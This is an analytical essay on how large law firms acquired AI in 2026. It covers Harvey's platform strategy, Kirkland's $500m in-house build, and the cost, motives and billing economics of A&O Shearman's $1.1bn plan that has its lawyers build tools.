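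### Harvey's move from assistant to platform

Some critics call Harvey an overpriced "wrapper", a thin layer of software around someone else's model. Roberts and Wilkins disagree, though neither had used the product. They describe five stages of growth, each absorbing the earlier ones. Harvey started as a general assistant and added the security controls that law firms wanted. It became a platform when customers could organise their work by matter and build their own workflows on it. It then added shared workspaces for law firms, clients and other advisers, and finally began to run a marketplace and set benchmarks for what others build.

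Roberts and Wilkins report in *AI & the Legal Profession* that customers had built more than 18,000 workflows and 25,000 agents on Harvey. These totals show that firms are putting some of their methods into Harvey's system, but not to what extent, because an agent could be anything from a finance team's whole approach to loan review to a saved instruction that somebody used once.

The shared workspaces matter most for Harvey's relationship with law firms. In their visual guide to the essay, *Harvey's Strategic Evolution*, Roberts and Wilkins call the law firm "the distribution node, not the centre of the matter". On this reading, Harvey reaches companies through the firms that advise them. A client invited into a workspace by its law firm learns how the software works, and could later license it and do some of the legal work itself. Harvey would keep the customer even if the law firm lost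 that work.

A platform can also add features that compete with its customers' products. In August 2026 Harvey promoted a Playbook Builder with the slogan "Turn Your Standards Into Stronger Reviews". The tool sounds similar to Analyze, the ContractMatrix module that A&O Shearman had launched 13 months earlier. If the two do much the same job, a company that already pays for Harvey has less reason to buy ContractMatrix, unless A&O Shearman's playbooks or advice are better.

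Harvey has also started to train its own model, Tenet. It is built on an open-weight model, one whose developer published the numbers that determine its behaviour, which Harvey trained further for legal work. Ambrogi reported that Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, said part of the new money would pay for later generations of Tenet. Having its own model could make Harvey less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have become its competitors.

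### The model companies start selling to lawyers

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, released legal add-ons for its business platform early in 2026. Investors sold shares in software companies because they feared AI would take over those companies' business. In late February, Anthropic announced that Harvey and two other companies would connect their legal resources to Claude, which presented Anthropic as a partner of such suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026). By May, it had released 12 more tools for fields such as corporate and employment law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) concluded that Anthropic wanted to become a major direct provider.

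OpenAI followed in September with Astra for Law, which it built into its GPT-6 Astra model and tuned for precise and thorough legal work (Lewallen, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms*). OpenAI's start-up fund was Harvey's first institutional investor and still took part in the June 2025 funding round. Harvey (2026) did not name the fund among the investors in the September 2026 round, though the fund may have kept its existing shares.

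Harvey therefore both buys from these companies and competes with them. General models now match or beat specialised legal models on standard benchmarks, according to the research company Sacra, so legal AI companies have to compete on how well their products fit into a firm's work. A law firm's own software faces the same pressure, because a tool built to make up for a model's weakness may become unnecessary within months. Artificial Lawyer, in *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), expected new models to keep improving gradually and considered the current ones already very useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision.

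### Four routes that rivals took

On 28 May 2026, Kirkland & Ellis announced that it would spend $500m on its own AI platform. It expected to spend more than $100m of this in 2026 and the rest over the next three to four years, while still paying for licences to other companies' tools, according to the *Financial Times* report extracted in beSpacific's *Kirkland & Ellis to spend $500mn building its own AI technology*. Thomson Reuters calculated that the first year's spending is about 1% of Kirkland's annual revenue. Outside companies are helping to build the platform but cannot sell the technology to anyone else, and Kirkland owns all of it or has the right to, according to The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform*.

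Kirkland said its AI and innovation team had more than 180 engineers and data scientists. But only about 50 dedicated AI engineers were working on the programme in June 2026, about 35 of them from partner companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026). More than 250 Kirkland lawyers, including about 100 equity partners, were also involved.

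The lawyers' time costs money too, though probably much less than the engineering. If each of the 250 lawyers gave 100 hours that clients would have bought at $1,500 an hour (the hours and rate are invented), Kirkland would forgo $37.5m, less than a tenth of its cash budget. Most of the value of A&O Shearman's plan, by contrast, is in lawyers' time.

The platform's best-known part is a tool for setting up private equity funds. Kirkland is building it with Palantir under a multiyear partnership. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) said it would support more than 1,000 lawyers from the first fund documents through to compliance. It also covers side letters, the separate agreements that give individual investors special terms. A fund with 200 investors might sign dozens of these letters and have to comply with them all for ten years. Lawyers have traditionally tracked these terms in spreadsheets and from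 memory, which probably explains why A&O Shearman, Latham & Watkins and the US firm Fried Frank have also worked on fund formation tools.

On 23 April 2026 Freshfields, another magic circle firm, announced a multi-year agreement to develop legal software and agents directly with Anthropic, a model company. Freshfields had already given 5,700 employees access to Claude through its own platform, and it will get early access to future models (Freshfields, 2026). It reported that use of Claude rose by about 500% in the first six weeks, but it gave no starting figure, so the rise could be from a very low base. The two companies also plan to work out new ways for Freshfields to provide legal services to Anthropic, which makes Anthropic a client as well as a supplier.

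Freshfields and Anthropic did not reveal the financial terms, and the tools could later go on sale to other law firms, according to The Global Legal Post's *Freshfields seeks to ‘co-innovate at pace’ with Anthropic partnership*. Shares in Thomson Reuters and in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell on the day of the announcement. Freshfields also uses legal AI software from Microsoft, Thomson Reuters and the German company Beck-Noxtua, and more than 5,000 of its employees use AI tools built with Google technology.

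Latham & Watkins chose to build with Harvey, and its lawyers are working with Harvey's engineers on the fund formation product announced in October 2026. Latham's chief information officer, Rene Mendoza, told Lewallen that the product will be separate from the main assistant but within Harvey's suite. Latham also advised Harvey on its September funding round, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

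Latham was also among the firms developing legal technology with OpenAI when Astra for Law launched, along with two other US firms, Sullivan & Cromwell and Ropes & Gray. Earlier that year, Sullivan & Cromwell had told a US bankruptcy court that a major filing contained several AI "hallucinations".

| Project | Who supplies the model | Who builds the tool | Who owns the result | Cash or lawyers' time |
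|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland's platform | Undisclosed; Kirkland can switch models | Kirkland's engineers and lawyers, Palantir and other companies | Kirkland, or it has the right to | $500m in cash, plus time from more than 250 lawyers |
| Freshfields and Anthropic | Anthropic | Both | Undisclosed; other firms may be able to buy it | Undisclosed |
| Latham and Harvey | Undisclosed | Latham's lawyers and Harvey's engineers | Undisclosed; Harvey may market it | Lawyers' time; any cash undisclosed |
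| Astra for Law | OpenAI | OpenAI, working with selected firms | Undisclosed, but presumably OpenAI | Undisclosed |

Only Kirkland has published a budget and said who will own the technology. The Freshfields and Latham projects resemble A&O Shearman's 2025 agents, since each firm contributes expertise to a product that competitors may later buy. Such a firm can count on a head start and some influence over the design. A share of the sales could be worth more than either, but Freshfields and Latham have not said whether they will get one.

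### The case for buying

Supporters of buying legal AI emphasise how quickly and widely a firm can introduce it. Ashurst said its trial had shown what training its people needed, which let it introduce Harvey in all its offices at once. Its chief executive, Paul Jenkins, expected the tool to make the firm more efficient, help it redesign how it works and create more value for clients. A firm that builds its own assistant would need years to catch up, and its lawyers would have nothing to use in the meantime.

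Trust is another reason to buy. Harvey has already passed the security reviews of hundreds of law firms, so a technology committee that chooses it is unlikely to face much criticism. Roberts and Wilkins quote Marc Andrusko of the venture capital firm a16z as saying, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." a16z has an interest in that view because it has invested in Harvey, but the number of large firms among Harvey's customers supports it.

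A supplier can also spend more than any one customer. Harvey raised more in its September 2026 round than Kirkland plans to spend on its platform over several years, and it can spread its spending over 3,000 customers. When a better model comes out, Harvey adds it to its product. Customers had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Harvey by early August 2026. A law firm that builds its own tools has to test each new model itself.

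The main objection is that a firm puts its knowledge into a system that another company controls. Harvey now addresses that worry directly by promising to help legal teams "own their intelligence". But ownership is worth much less if a firm cannot take its workflows, or a model tuned on its documents, to another supplier, and Harvey did not say whether firms could do so when it announced the September funding.

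### The case for building

Jon Ballis, Kirkland's chair, says widely available AI tools help law firms by "raising the floor for everyone". But Kirkland has to do more than use them, because "we don't get hired for the floor", he told the *Financial Times*. A company that pays some of the highest fees in the world for a difficult acquisition wants advice that other firms cannot give.

Firms that build their own tools argue that this advice draws on knowledge no supplier has. Kirkland & Ellis says its fund tool differs from off-the-shelf products because it uses the firm's own transaction history and the judgement of its senior lawyers. About ten years ago, the firm already had a private database, CTRAN, that collected the terms of past acquisitions so that lawyers could spot trends and use them for clients. Saunders, in *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, considers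 the database an advantage that competitors could not easily copy.

Ownership also lets a firm decide what to develop next, how to protect its data and whether to sell the result. Confidentiality alone can justify ownership. Saunders reported that the Singapore firm Allen & Gledhill runs a custom language model platform on its own premises to meet the requirements of financial services clients there. Simmons & Simmons built its assistant, Percy, in-house in 2023, and 87% of the firm's fee earners had adopted it within a year. That suggests a much smaller firm than Kirkland can build a tool its lawyers will use, though Saunders gives no figures for the quality of Percy's answers.

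Kirkland connects building its own AI with a change in how it charges. According to LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026), Ballis wants to "lean into" pricing based on the value of the work. The firm could then keep part of the saving when AI makes its lawyers faster, as it could with a fixed fee, at least while competitors cannot do the same work as cheaply. Kirkland should be able to hold that price for longer with a tool that only it has than with one that 3,000 organisations can license.

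The risk is that general models catch up before the investment pays off. Kirkland has designed its platform so that it can replace the underlying model without rebuilding the rest, which protects it from depending on a single supplier. It is less protected if a standard product can do what its custom software does. Saunders warned that $500m would then be "a very expensive lesson". Kirkland did not tell Bloomberg Law what return it expects, or what would make it reconsider if AI capabilities became cheap and common sooner than planned.

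Freshfields has found it just as hard to measure the benefit of bought technology. Its executives told The Global Legal Post that the Google tools saved time reviewing and summarising documents, but they could not estimate an overall return. Many firms still use AI on too small a scale to see its effect on the whole business. Gil Perez, Freshfields' chief innovation officer, did not think anyone in the industry had solved the problem.

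## What did the firm commit to in November 2026, and how new was it?

On 5 November 2026 A&O Shearman committed $1.1bn to AI over five years. Kirkland & Ellis had announced a cash budget of $500m in May. Most of A&O Shearman's figure is the value of its own lawyers' time, because each practice must now spend at least 3% of its time building AI tools and services for its area of law.

### The terms

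The partners agreed to the plan, which Harris-Davison put at more than 5% of the firm's annual revenue. The firm will track the hours. Each practice head can assign a few people to the work full time or spread it across the group.

Suppose a practice has 100 lawyers who each bill 1,800 hours a year. Its 3% comes to 5,400 hours, which is three lawyers working full-time or 54 hours from each of the 100. Three full-time lawyers could learn the software properly and finish a tool, but the experienced lawyers whose knowledge the practice most wants in the tool are the hardest to spare. Fifty-four hours a year is about 70 minutes a week, which is enough to test a draft or correct a playbook but probably too little to design anything.

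The 3% is a minimum for the practice as a whole, so some lawyers may never work on a tool. City AM's headline about lawyers "ordered to sacrifice billable hours" makes it sound more like an obligation on each lawyer than it is.

Reports also differ on what the 3% is a percentage of. Harris-Davison wrote of billable hours, while Chronicle.lu, Peacock and The Global Legal Post's *News About A&O Shearman* wrote of each practice's time. Lawyers also spend time on training, bids for new work and administration. If a lawyer works 2,300 hours and bills 1,800 of them, 3% is 54 hours if it applies to billable hours and 69 if it applies to all working time.

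"Tools and services" is a broad category too. Writing a playbook for Analyze would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a practice could count the hours it spends updating a precedent that ContractMatrix searches, or discussing with a client how AI might change a piece of work. The firm has set a target for hours but has not announced one for the number of tools, their accuracy or the savings they bring to clients.

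### What the $1.1bn is made of

Spread evenly over five years, $1.1bn is $220m a year, or about 6% of the firm's $3.7bn revenue. The firm has not published the split between lawyers' time and cash. LawFuel valued the time at 3% of revenue, about $111m a year or $555m over five years. That is just over half the total, which fits the firm's statement that lawyers' time makes up the majority.

The estimate assumes that revenue stays flat, that every practice gives exactly 3%, and that the firm values an hour at the average fee it collects for one. It also treats all revenue as payment for lawyers' hours, though licence fees are too small to change the result much. The other assumptions matter more. This table changes one at a time, using invented but plausible figures:

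| Assumption | Lawyers' time over five years | Share of $1.1bn |
|---|---|---|
| LawFuel's estimate | $555m | 50% |
| Revenue grows 5% a year | $644m | 59% |
| The firm uses its list rates, of which clients pay 85% on average | $653m | 59% |
| The 3% covers all working time, not only billable hours | $709m | 64% |
| Practices give 4% | $740m | 67% |

Only the last two rows involve more work than LawFuel's estimate. In the third row, the lawyers do the same work and the firm puts a higher price on it. The same may be true of the second row, if revenue grows because the firm raises its rates. The value of the work also depends on the lawyers' seniority. A practice's 5,400 hours are worth $2.7m if associates do the work at $500 an hour, and $6.5m if partners do it at $1,200.

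If time makes up most of the $1.1bn, everything else comes to less than $550m. The rest could include developers' salaries, computing, training and payments to Harvey and Microsoft. The firm was already paying some of these costs before November. The cash leaving the firm could therefore be a small sum or about as much as Kirkland's whole budget. LawFuel concluded that A&O Shearman's headline figure is bigger than Kirkland's, but that nobody outside the firm knows how the two compare in money actually spent.

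Lawyers' time also affects the accounts differently from a payment to a supplier. Paying a software company $111m would reduce the firm's profit by that amount, subject to how it spread the cost over the years, whereas diverting $111m of lawyers' hours loses only the fees that clients would have paid for them. At worst, the firm would lose the full $111m. That would reduce profit by about 7% from the latest year's $1.6bn, or by about $200,000 for an equity partner on the average $2.9m.

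The firm has to negotiate prices with suppliers, but nobody negotiates the value of an hour its lawyers spend on a prototype. An hour with a list price of $600 adds $600 to the total, even if the practice abandons the prototype the next day. The $1.1bn therefore measures what the firm intends to put in, at prices it sets itself.

Harvey claims in its customer story that each person saves an average of two to three hours a week, about twice what the plan would take from each lawyer. If that is right, the firm could meet the 3% from time that its existing tools have already freed.

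### Who builds, who pays and with what

Until 2026 the Markets Innovation Group did most of the building, with help from lawyers elsewhere. Senior lawyers in the relevant practices, including the antitrust partner James Webber, worked with the group and with Harvey on the four agents of April 2025. The group and the AI advisory practice then had about 30 people between them. Three per cent of nearly 4,000 lawyers' time is equivalent to almost 120 full-time people, about four times as many.

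Those 120 would be lawyers, however, and reports of the plan don't mention hiring software developers to match. A finance lawyer can write a playbook, draft instructions for a model and mark its answers, but it takes a developer to connect a tool to a client's document store or stop one client's lawyers from seeing another's files. Unless the central team grows, or its software lets lawyers do more of this work themselves, the practices could produce ideas much faster than the firm can turn them into products.

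The partners have always paid for the firm's AI work through their shared profit pool, and they still will. But each practice must now also contribute some of its own hours, and the time records will show any shortfall. A practice head with three large deals closing in the same month still has to find the 3% or make it up later. Reports do not say whether the firm will lower the practices' fee targets to compensate.

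Clients may also pay for some of it. Wakeling told Harris-Davison that the firm designs each AI solution with the client and wants to talk earlier about "how the work, the relationship and the economics can evolve with AI". By November the firm had won contracts for AI-powered legal services in several jurisdictions, so it may recover part of the cost from the first client to use a tool. Reports of the plan do not describe a new revenue share like the one the firm agreed with Harvey in 2025.

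The clearest difference is the range of practices. The firm's earlier products came mostly from finance, regulation and contract work, though not all came from London. Patrick Mischo, who manages the Luxembourg office, told Chronicle.lu that its team had been at the forefront of legal technology for years, and named three of its tools: FundsFlow DocMaker, Boards by A&O Shearman and the AI Classifier.

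The new duty also covers practices with less repetitive work. A fund practice may review hundreds of similar side letters and can spread the cost of a tool over them. A team defending a company in a single large lawsuit has fewer documents that raise the same legal questions, though it may still want help with chronologies or witness statements. The firm asks both for the same 3%, which avoids an argument over which practices should be exempt but will probably also produce some tools that few people use.

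The outside technology has changed least. Lawyers were still using Harvey in September 2026. The firm's usage total for that month combines Harvey with ContractMatrix, so it doesn't show whether lawyers were moving from Harvey's product to the firm's own. Even if they all moved, the firm might still depend on Harvey, because ContractMatrix uses Harvey's model.

ContractMatrix runs on Microsoft's cloud, and in 2024 Wakeling foresaw a very long-term partnership with Microsoft. Reports of the November plan do not mention replacing either supplier. The firm was also still looking outside for ideas, having announced a new Fuse group four months earlier.

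### How far does "in-house" describe it?

The firm calls the plan "lawyer-led", which is more accurate than calling it a move from bought AI to in-house AI. "In-house" is also confusing because lawyers use it for a company's own legal department. A&O Shearman has described ContractMatrix as an app for in-house counsel, meaning its clients' lawyers.

If the employment practice built a tool to review settlement agreements, its lawyers would decide which terms to look for, supply the precedents and mark the test results. Developers in the central team would turn their work into a module of ContractMatrix. When someone uploaded an agreement, the module would send the text to a model from OpenAI or Harvey. The system would run on Microsoft's computers.

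In this example the firm handles all the legal content and testing in-house, and most of the application, but outside suppliers provide the model and the cloud. If the model keeps misreading a clause, the lawyers can rewrite their instructions, add a check or switch to another model, but they cannot fix the model. If a supplier raises its prices, the firm has to pay more, bear the cost of switching suppliers or use the tool less.

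The firm gains some independence by keeping the legal content separate. It can reuse a well-written playbook and a set of test agreements with a different model, provided that its supplier contracts allow this and it stores them in a portable form. A workflow that exists only in Harvey's product would be harder to move. It is unknown which kind the practices will mostly build, and "AI tools tailored to its area of law" could describe either. A practice could spend its whole 3% writing workflows in Harvey and still meet the terms as the press reported them.

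The plan therefore fits Wakeling's 2025 statement that the firm's approach was to partner with technology companies. It gives the lawyers more of the work within those partnerships.

### A new duty, or a price on work already under way?

Much of what A&O Shearman announced in November 2026 was not new. About a year earlier, it was already calling ContractMatrix Vantage "another lawyer-led tool", and its regulatory and finance lawyers were building a module with the central team. When it reported its annual results in July 2026, the firm said it was embedding its legal expertise into AI systems, and in November it used almost the same phrase to explain what it had learned from four years of testing. LawFuel called the firm an early mover doubling down.

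On this view the firm took a method it had used since ContractMatrix, or even MarginMatrix, and announced a value for five more years of it. A large number was obviously useful in November 2026, less than six months after Kirkland's. Some of the hours may not be new either. A practice could reach 3% without changing much if it already has lawyers who keep its precedents up to date and the firm counts their work as AI development when the precedents feed ContractMatrix.

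Whether the plan was a real shift depends on how much time lawyers were already spending on building tools, which the firm has not published. A generous estimate is 63,000 hours a year, assuming 1,800 hours for each of the 30 people in the central team, although some of them were advising clients, and 30 hours for each of 300 other lawyers. That is about 0.9% of the whole firm's billable time, which is 7.2 million hours at 1,800 for each of 4,000 lawyers. The new minimum is 216,000 hours, more than three times the estimate. If the plan only put a price on existing work, the 300 lawyers would have had to give 540 hours each, nearly a third of their billable year and far more than anything the firm has described.

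The plan also changes how the work starts. Previously the Markets Innovation Group worked with lawyers across the firm to identify opportunities, so partners with no interest in AI could wait to be approached. Now the head of each practice has to find a use for the time. LawFuel thought that diverting 3% of fee-earning time was arguably more radical than spending money, because it changes what counts as productive work. That seems right, especially for associates, who have had good reason to avoid tasks they could not bill. It would be less true if hours spent on tools did not count towards associates' targets, and reports of the plan do not include that detail.

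The plan is better read as turning a specialist team's existing way of working into a new obligation for everyone, while keeping the firm's existing suppliers. How much this changes depends on enforcement, and the firm has not announced any consequence for a practice group that falls short. The pressure will be greatest in busy months, when an hour spent on a tool costs the firm an hour's fees and the partners who must release their associates have clients waiting.

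## Why did the firm move to tools built by its own lawyers?

A&O Shearman says it based the plan on four years of trying different ways to deploy AI. It found that the technology "has the most meaningful impact" when legal teams "embed deep product expertise into AI systems" and use those systems across one area of law, Harris-Davison reported. "Product" here probably means a type of deal, such as a derivative or a leveraged loan, as it does among finance lawyers. Press reports of the plan do not identify the approaches the firm compared or explain how it measured their impact.

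David Wakeling wants to redesign services as well as speed up drafting. In loan review, for example, a firm could do more than give associates a tool for reading each agreement faster. It could load a bank's whole loan portfolio once, check it again whenever the law changes, and charge a yearly fee. A specialist would then have to decide in advance what the system should look for.

Besides quality, the firm had commercial motives. Its rivals can now buy Harvey, it earns less from faster work when clients pay by the hour, and a $1.1bn commitment attracts attention.

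### Do specialist tools work better?

A loan review tool written by finance specialists always checks the definition of profit behind a debt limit, but a general assistant may report only the headline percentage if a junior lawyer doesn't know to ask for more. A specialist tool should therefore help most when its user knows less than the people who built it.

A&O Shearman claims that specialist tools give clients more value than generic ones, according to Chronicle.lu. Francesca Bennetts of the Markets Innovation Group makes a similar point in the firm's article on its AI work: "This isn't generic generative AI."

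The ninefold growth in demand for ContractMatrix is weak evidence that clients prefer specialist tools, because demand for legal AI of every kind was rising. The number of customers for Harvey, a general legal assistant, also grew roughly ninefold in the 15 months to September 2026.

The 2025 trial with law students only partly supports the claim. Vincent AI invented less content than o1-preview, but it is a broad legal product, so the trial supports grounding answers in sources more than it supports building a separate tool for each area of law.

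General models' strong results on legal benchmarks are a smaller problem for A&O Shearman than for a company that trains its own legal model, because the firm can use its lawyers' questions and playbooks with any model. But a strong model may identify that it needs the definition of profit without the specialist's list, which would make the list less useful. It is much less likely to have information about what a particular bank accepted in its last ten negotiations, so tools that contain this kind of private knowledge should keep their advantage longest.

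The firm could test its claim by giving the same 200 loan agreements to associates using Harvey and associates using a Vantage module, then having specialists mark the answers without knowing which tool produced them. Early adopters reported 95% accuracy for Analyze, the firm's contract review module, but without a figure for a general assistant on the same contracts.

### Standing out when rivals have Harvey

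Rivals such as Addleshaw Goddard now have Harvey too, so a firm that wants to offer clients something different has to add something of its own, most obviously its specialists' experience. Hervé Ekué, the global managing partner, said AI "sharpens how we compete".

Wakeling argued in 2025 that technology companies would struggle to build such tools without a law firm. Most law firms lack the money and technical skills to build custom AI tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That protects A&O Shearman from smaller competitors more than from its peers. Freshfields runs a Lab where programmers and lawyers work "on equal terms". Its clients can buy access to a ready-made platform for due diligence, restructuring or data processing, or pay the Lab to adapt it. Linklaters, another magic circle firm, sells a product called Applied Intelligence.

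The firm's history counts against this explanation, because its lawyers were building their own tools before many competitors had Harvey. They built MarginMatrix in 2015 and ContractMatrix in 2023.

The firm also offers its tools, including the 2025 agents, to the competitors it supposedly wants to stand apart from. A firm that cared only about standing out would keep its best tools for its own lawyers. A&O Shearman might be holding back its newest tools and selling older ones, but it has not described any such policy. Harvey's spread therefore better explains why the firm expanded its tool-building in 2026 than why it started.

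### Who keeps the saving when the work gets faster?

Law firms price most of their work by the hour, which the Thomson Reuters Institute calls a "labor theory of value". The institute, whose parent company sells software to law firms, expects firms that hold strictly to the billable hour to have problems once AI speeds up their work.

In the earlier example, a job falls from 100 hours to 70 at $600 an hour. That 30% cut is also the firm's own estimate for ContractMatrix reviews. The title of London Futurists' 2024 podcast episode with Wakeling, *Gen AI cuts costs by 30%*, presents the estimate as a cut in costs, but whose costs fall depends on the type of fee. In the table, the firm has 100 hours of lawyers' time. With AI, it can either sell the spare 30 hours to another client at the same rate or leave them unsold.

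| Fee | Client pays | Client saves | Firm earns if the 30 hours go unsold | Firm earns if it sells them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, no AI | $60,000 | n/a | $60,000 (no spare hours) | n/a |
| Hourly, with AI | $42,000 | $18,000 | $42,000 | $60,000 |
| Fixed at $60,000, with AI | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $78,000 |
| Fixed at $51,000, with AI | $51,000 | $9,000 | $51,000 | $69,000 |

Under hourly billing, the firm has to find more work to earn what it did before. It could instead raise its rate by 43%, to $857 an hour, but a client would notice. A fixed fee of $51,000 splits the saving equally between the client and the firm, provided the firm can sell the spare time.

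The type of fee matters even more when the firm has to build the tool first. Suppose lawyers spend 500 hours on it that would otherwise have earned $300,000. At the $60,000 fixed fee, each job brings in up to $18,000 more than before, so the firm recovers the cost after 17 jobs. At a $51,000 fee, it needs 34 jobs. Under hourly billing, it never recovers the cost from these jobs unless the tool wins work that would have gone elsewhere. So a firm that asks its lawyers to build tools has a strong reason to change how it charges.

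Selling the tools is the other way to earn money without selling hours, but it can provide only part of the return. In 2025 Wakeling told Legal IT Insider that ContractMatrix was "a nice business", and he later gave a range for its revenue that reached $90m a year. Even $90m would be less than the roughly $111m at which LawFuel valued a year of the lawyers' time, and the firm would also have to pay Microsoft, Harvey and the developers.

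Most of the firm's fees are still hourly, but its fixed-fee income rose 15% over two years, and Wakeling wants to discuss the economics of the work with clients earlier. Both are some evidence of a move towards fixed fees. A new competitor also appeared shortly before the plan. *‘The death of the billable hour’* (Peacock, 2026) reports that Wim Dejonghe, the senior partner when Allen & Overy adopted Harvey, has launched an AI-based law firm with a former Freshfields lawyer and others.

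But a 15% rise in fixed fees over two years is only about 7% a year, and the firm has not published the amount in dollars. Thomson Reuters puts alternative fees, which include fixed fees, at 15% to 25% of what sophisticated legal departments pay their outside lawyers. If fixed fees now bring in 20% of A&O Shearman's $3.7bn revenue, they rose by about $97m, from $643m to $740m. That increase would be less than the value of one year of the lawyers' time under the plan. Some of it may have come from higher prices or from clients who would have asked for a fixed fee anyway.

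Clients may slow the move away from hourly billing. Many are uneasy with alternative fees, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute, partly because they have little experience of them. Many heads of legal departments also came from law firms and are used to the billable hour. Reports of the November plan mention no target for fixed fees. Pricing gives the firm a good reason to build tools, but its income does not yet show that it has acted on that reason at scale.

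### A large number for clients and recruits

Publicity is the most likely reason A&O Shearman announced the $1.1bn figure. The firm could have announced the 3% rule without a dollar amount, and the figure came soon after Kirkland's $500m plan. Ekué said the investment "signals where we intend to take the firm over the next decade", which suggests that the firm wanted outsiders to notice.

The firm already used its AI work to attract clients. On its AI page, A&O Shearman advertises that the *Financial Times* named it the world's most innovative law firm in 2025, and lists awards for ContractMatrix and Vantage. In an article on its AI work, the firm says its first-hand experience of the technology has brought in clients who want advice on AI. In 2024 Wakeling's advisory practice was helping 80 of the largest global businesses deploy AI safely, according to London Futurists. A tool can therefore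 help the firm win advisory work even if it saves few hours and nobody buys it.

The firm also needs recruits. About 130 partners had left between the merger and October 2025, including 55 in the US and 34 in London, according to Legal Business. Some left after the firm decided to reduce the partnership. A public commitment to AI might persuade partners elsewhere that the firm is investing in its future, but some of the senior lawyers who left went to Paul, Weiss and Latham & Watkins, which also have AI projects. There is no public evidence that the announcement has attracted anyone, and it might put off associates who worry about meeting their billable-hours targets.

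Publicity alone poorly explains the 3% rule, because the firm tracks the hours and they cost it fees in busy months. An award or an advertising campaign would be much cheaper. Publicity better explains why the firm valued the time at its own prices and announced a five-year total.

The departures suggest that the firm also wanted to retain its specialists' knowledge, though it has not mentioned this motive. In June 2026, for example, the US firm Weil announced that it had hired Fiona Cumming, who co-led A&O Shearman's global fund finance practice. When a senior partner leaves, much of that partner's knowledge goes too, but the firm keeps any methods its specialists have already put into a playbook or a tool.

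### The 2026 results and staff cuts

Before the plan, the firm's revenue was flat and its profit was rising. Profit for the year to 30 April 2026 was $1.6bn, up from $1.4bn the year before (A&O Shearman, 2025). In sterling, turnover fell 3% to £2.8bn, and the profit ratio was 43%, according to the Law Gazette. Profit per equity partner rose 12%. In sterling it was £2.2m, the same as Allen & Overy paid in its last year before the merger, according to Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman posts flat revenue as PEP returns to pre-merger levels* (2026).

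Since revenue did not grow, the extra $200m or so of profit must have come from lower costs. In September 2024, the firm announced that it would cut its partnership by 10% and close its Johannesburg office and consulting business (Bloomberg Government, *A&O Shearman to Cut 10% of Partners, Close South Africa Post*, 2024). Legal Cheek's *A&O Shearman partners see pay climb to £2.2 million as revenue stalls* (2026) attributes the latest improvement largely to the smaller partnership.

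Revenue per partner rose 11.3% while revenue was flat, which implies about 10% fewer partners. But total profit grew slightly faster than profit per equity partner, which implies about 2% more equity partners. The firm presumably counts partners differently for the two measures. If so, the rise in profit per equity partner came from higher total profit, and partner departures helped mainly by reducing costs.

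A&O Shearman gives AI a small part in these results and does not estimate how much profit came from it. The firm lists "AI-enabled services" among the kinds of work that made its revenue more profitable, along with large transactions, major disputes and new regulation, and reports that its lawyers are working more efficiently. Ekué credited important client work and a streamlined operation.

The results may have made the plan easier for partners to accept. Even if the firm lost the full $111m a year in fees, it would still make more profit than in the 2025 financial year. Flat revenue was also a reason to look for new sources of income. But the firm has not linked its decision to either.

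The job cuts of May 2026 are weaker evidence about the AI plan. They affected around 20 roles in finance, marketing and IT, and apparently no partners or fee earners, according to Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman cuts business services roles in London*. The firm said its investment in its central business teams and in "technology and data" had created some roles and changed others, but did not mention AI. The Law Gazette followed the firm's statement with a paragraph about the firm's AI agents, which may lead readers to connect the agents with the cuts.

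Other firms did link job cuts to AI. Baker McKenzie partly attributed its likely cuts in February 2026 to the growing use of AI, and Freshfields cited AI when it laid off paralegals in Manchester in 2025. Their explanations are not evidence of A&O Shearman's reasons. A&O Shearman's cuts were also far too small to pay for the plan. If each role cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), the firm would save $2m, less than 2% of the value of the lawyers' time.

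### Objections and the firm's answers

LawFuel calls the diverted time "real revenue forgone". The firm says the plan is an investment for the next decade, but it has not published an expected return. The minimum commitment is about 216,000 of the firm's 7.2 million hours a year. If fixed-fee work takes up a fifth of the firm's hours, or 1.44 million, the new tools must save roughly 15% of those hours to replace the time lawyers spend building them, and the firm must sell all the hours saved. The firm claims twice that saving for contract reviews, so 15% is possible, but the tools would have to work across nearly all fixed-fee jobs, and few will be ready in the first years.

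Another objection is that lawyers are not software engineers. A banking partner may know exactly what a loan review should cover and still design a tool that is confusing to use or fails on a badly scanned document. Wakeling's answer is to rely on technology companies, and the firm's central team also includes developers. This is a good answer for tools that fit inside ContractMatrix or Harvey, where much of the software already exists, but a weaker one for a tool that needs its own design.

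Finished tools also need upkeep. A new statute can make a playbook wrong, and an instruction that worked with the old model may fail with a new one. Suppose the practices build 100 tools a year, retire none, and spend 100 hours a year testing and correcting each. After five years, the 500 tools would take 50,000 hours a year to maintain, nearly a quarter of the minimum commitment. Putting many tools on one platform would reduce the technical work, but a lawyer would still have to check the law in each. The firm has committees that oversee how it deploys AI, but reports of the plan do not say who will maintain the tools or decide when to withdraw one.

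Clients expect savings in time to lower their bills, Bloomberg Law reported. The firm says the plan should reduce costs, and it could use Wakeling's earlier conversations with clients to agree how to share the saving. LegalTech Talk's *LegalTech Diaries Volume 15*, an interview with PwC's law firm advisers, says that the firms that adopt AI fastest face the pricing question sooner but have more room to shape the outcome. PwC sells advice on this question, but a firm that proposes the $51,000 fee itself will probably still do better than one that waits for a client to demand $42,000.

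Courts may put less pressure on prices. LawFuel saw no rush by courts to cut fees, citing a US appeal court's decision on 30 October 2026 to uphold a $114,663 fee award to the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. But most of A&O Shearman's clients negotiate their fees, so they do not need a judge to reduce them.

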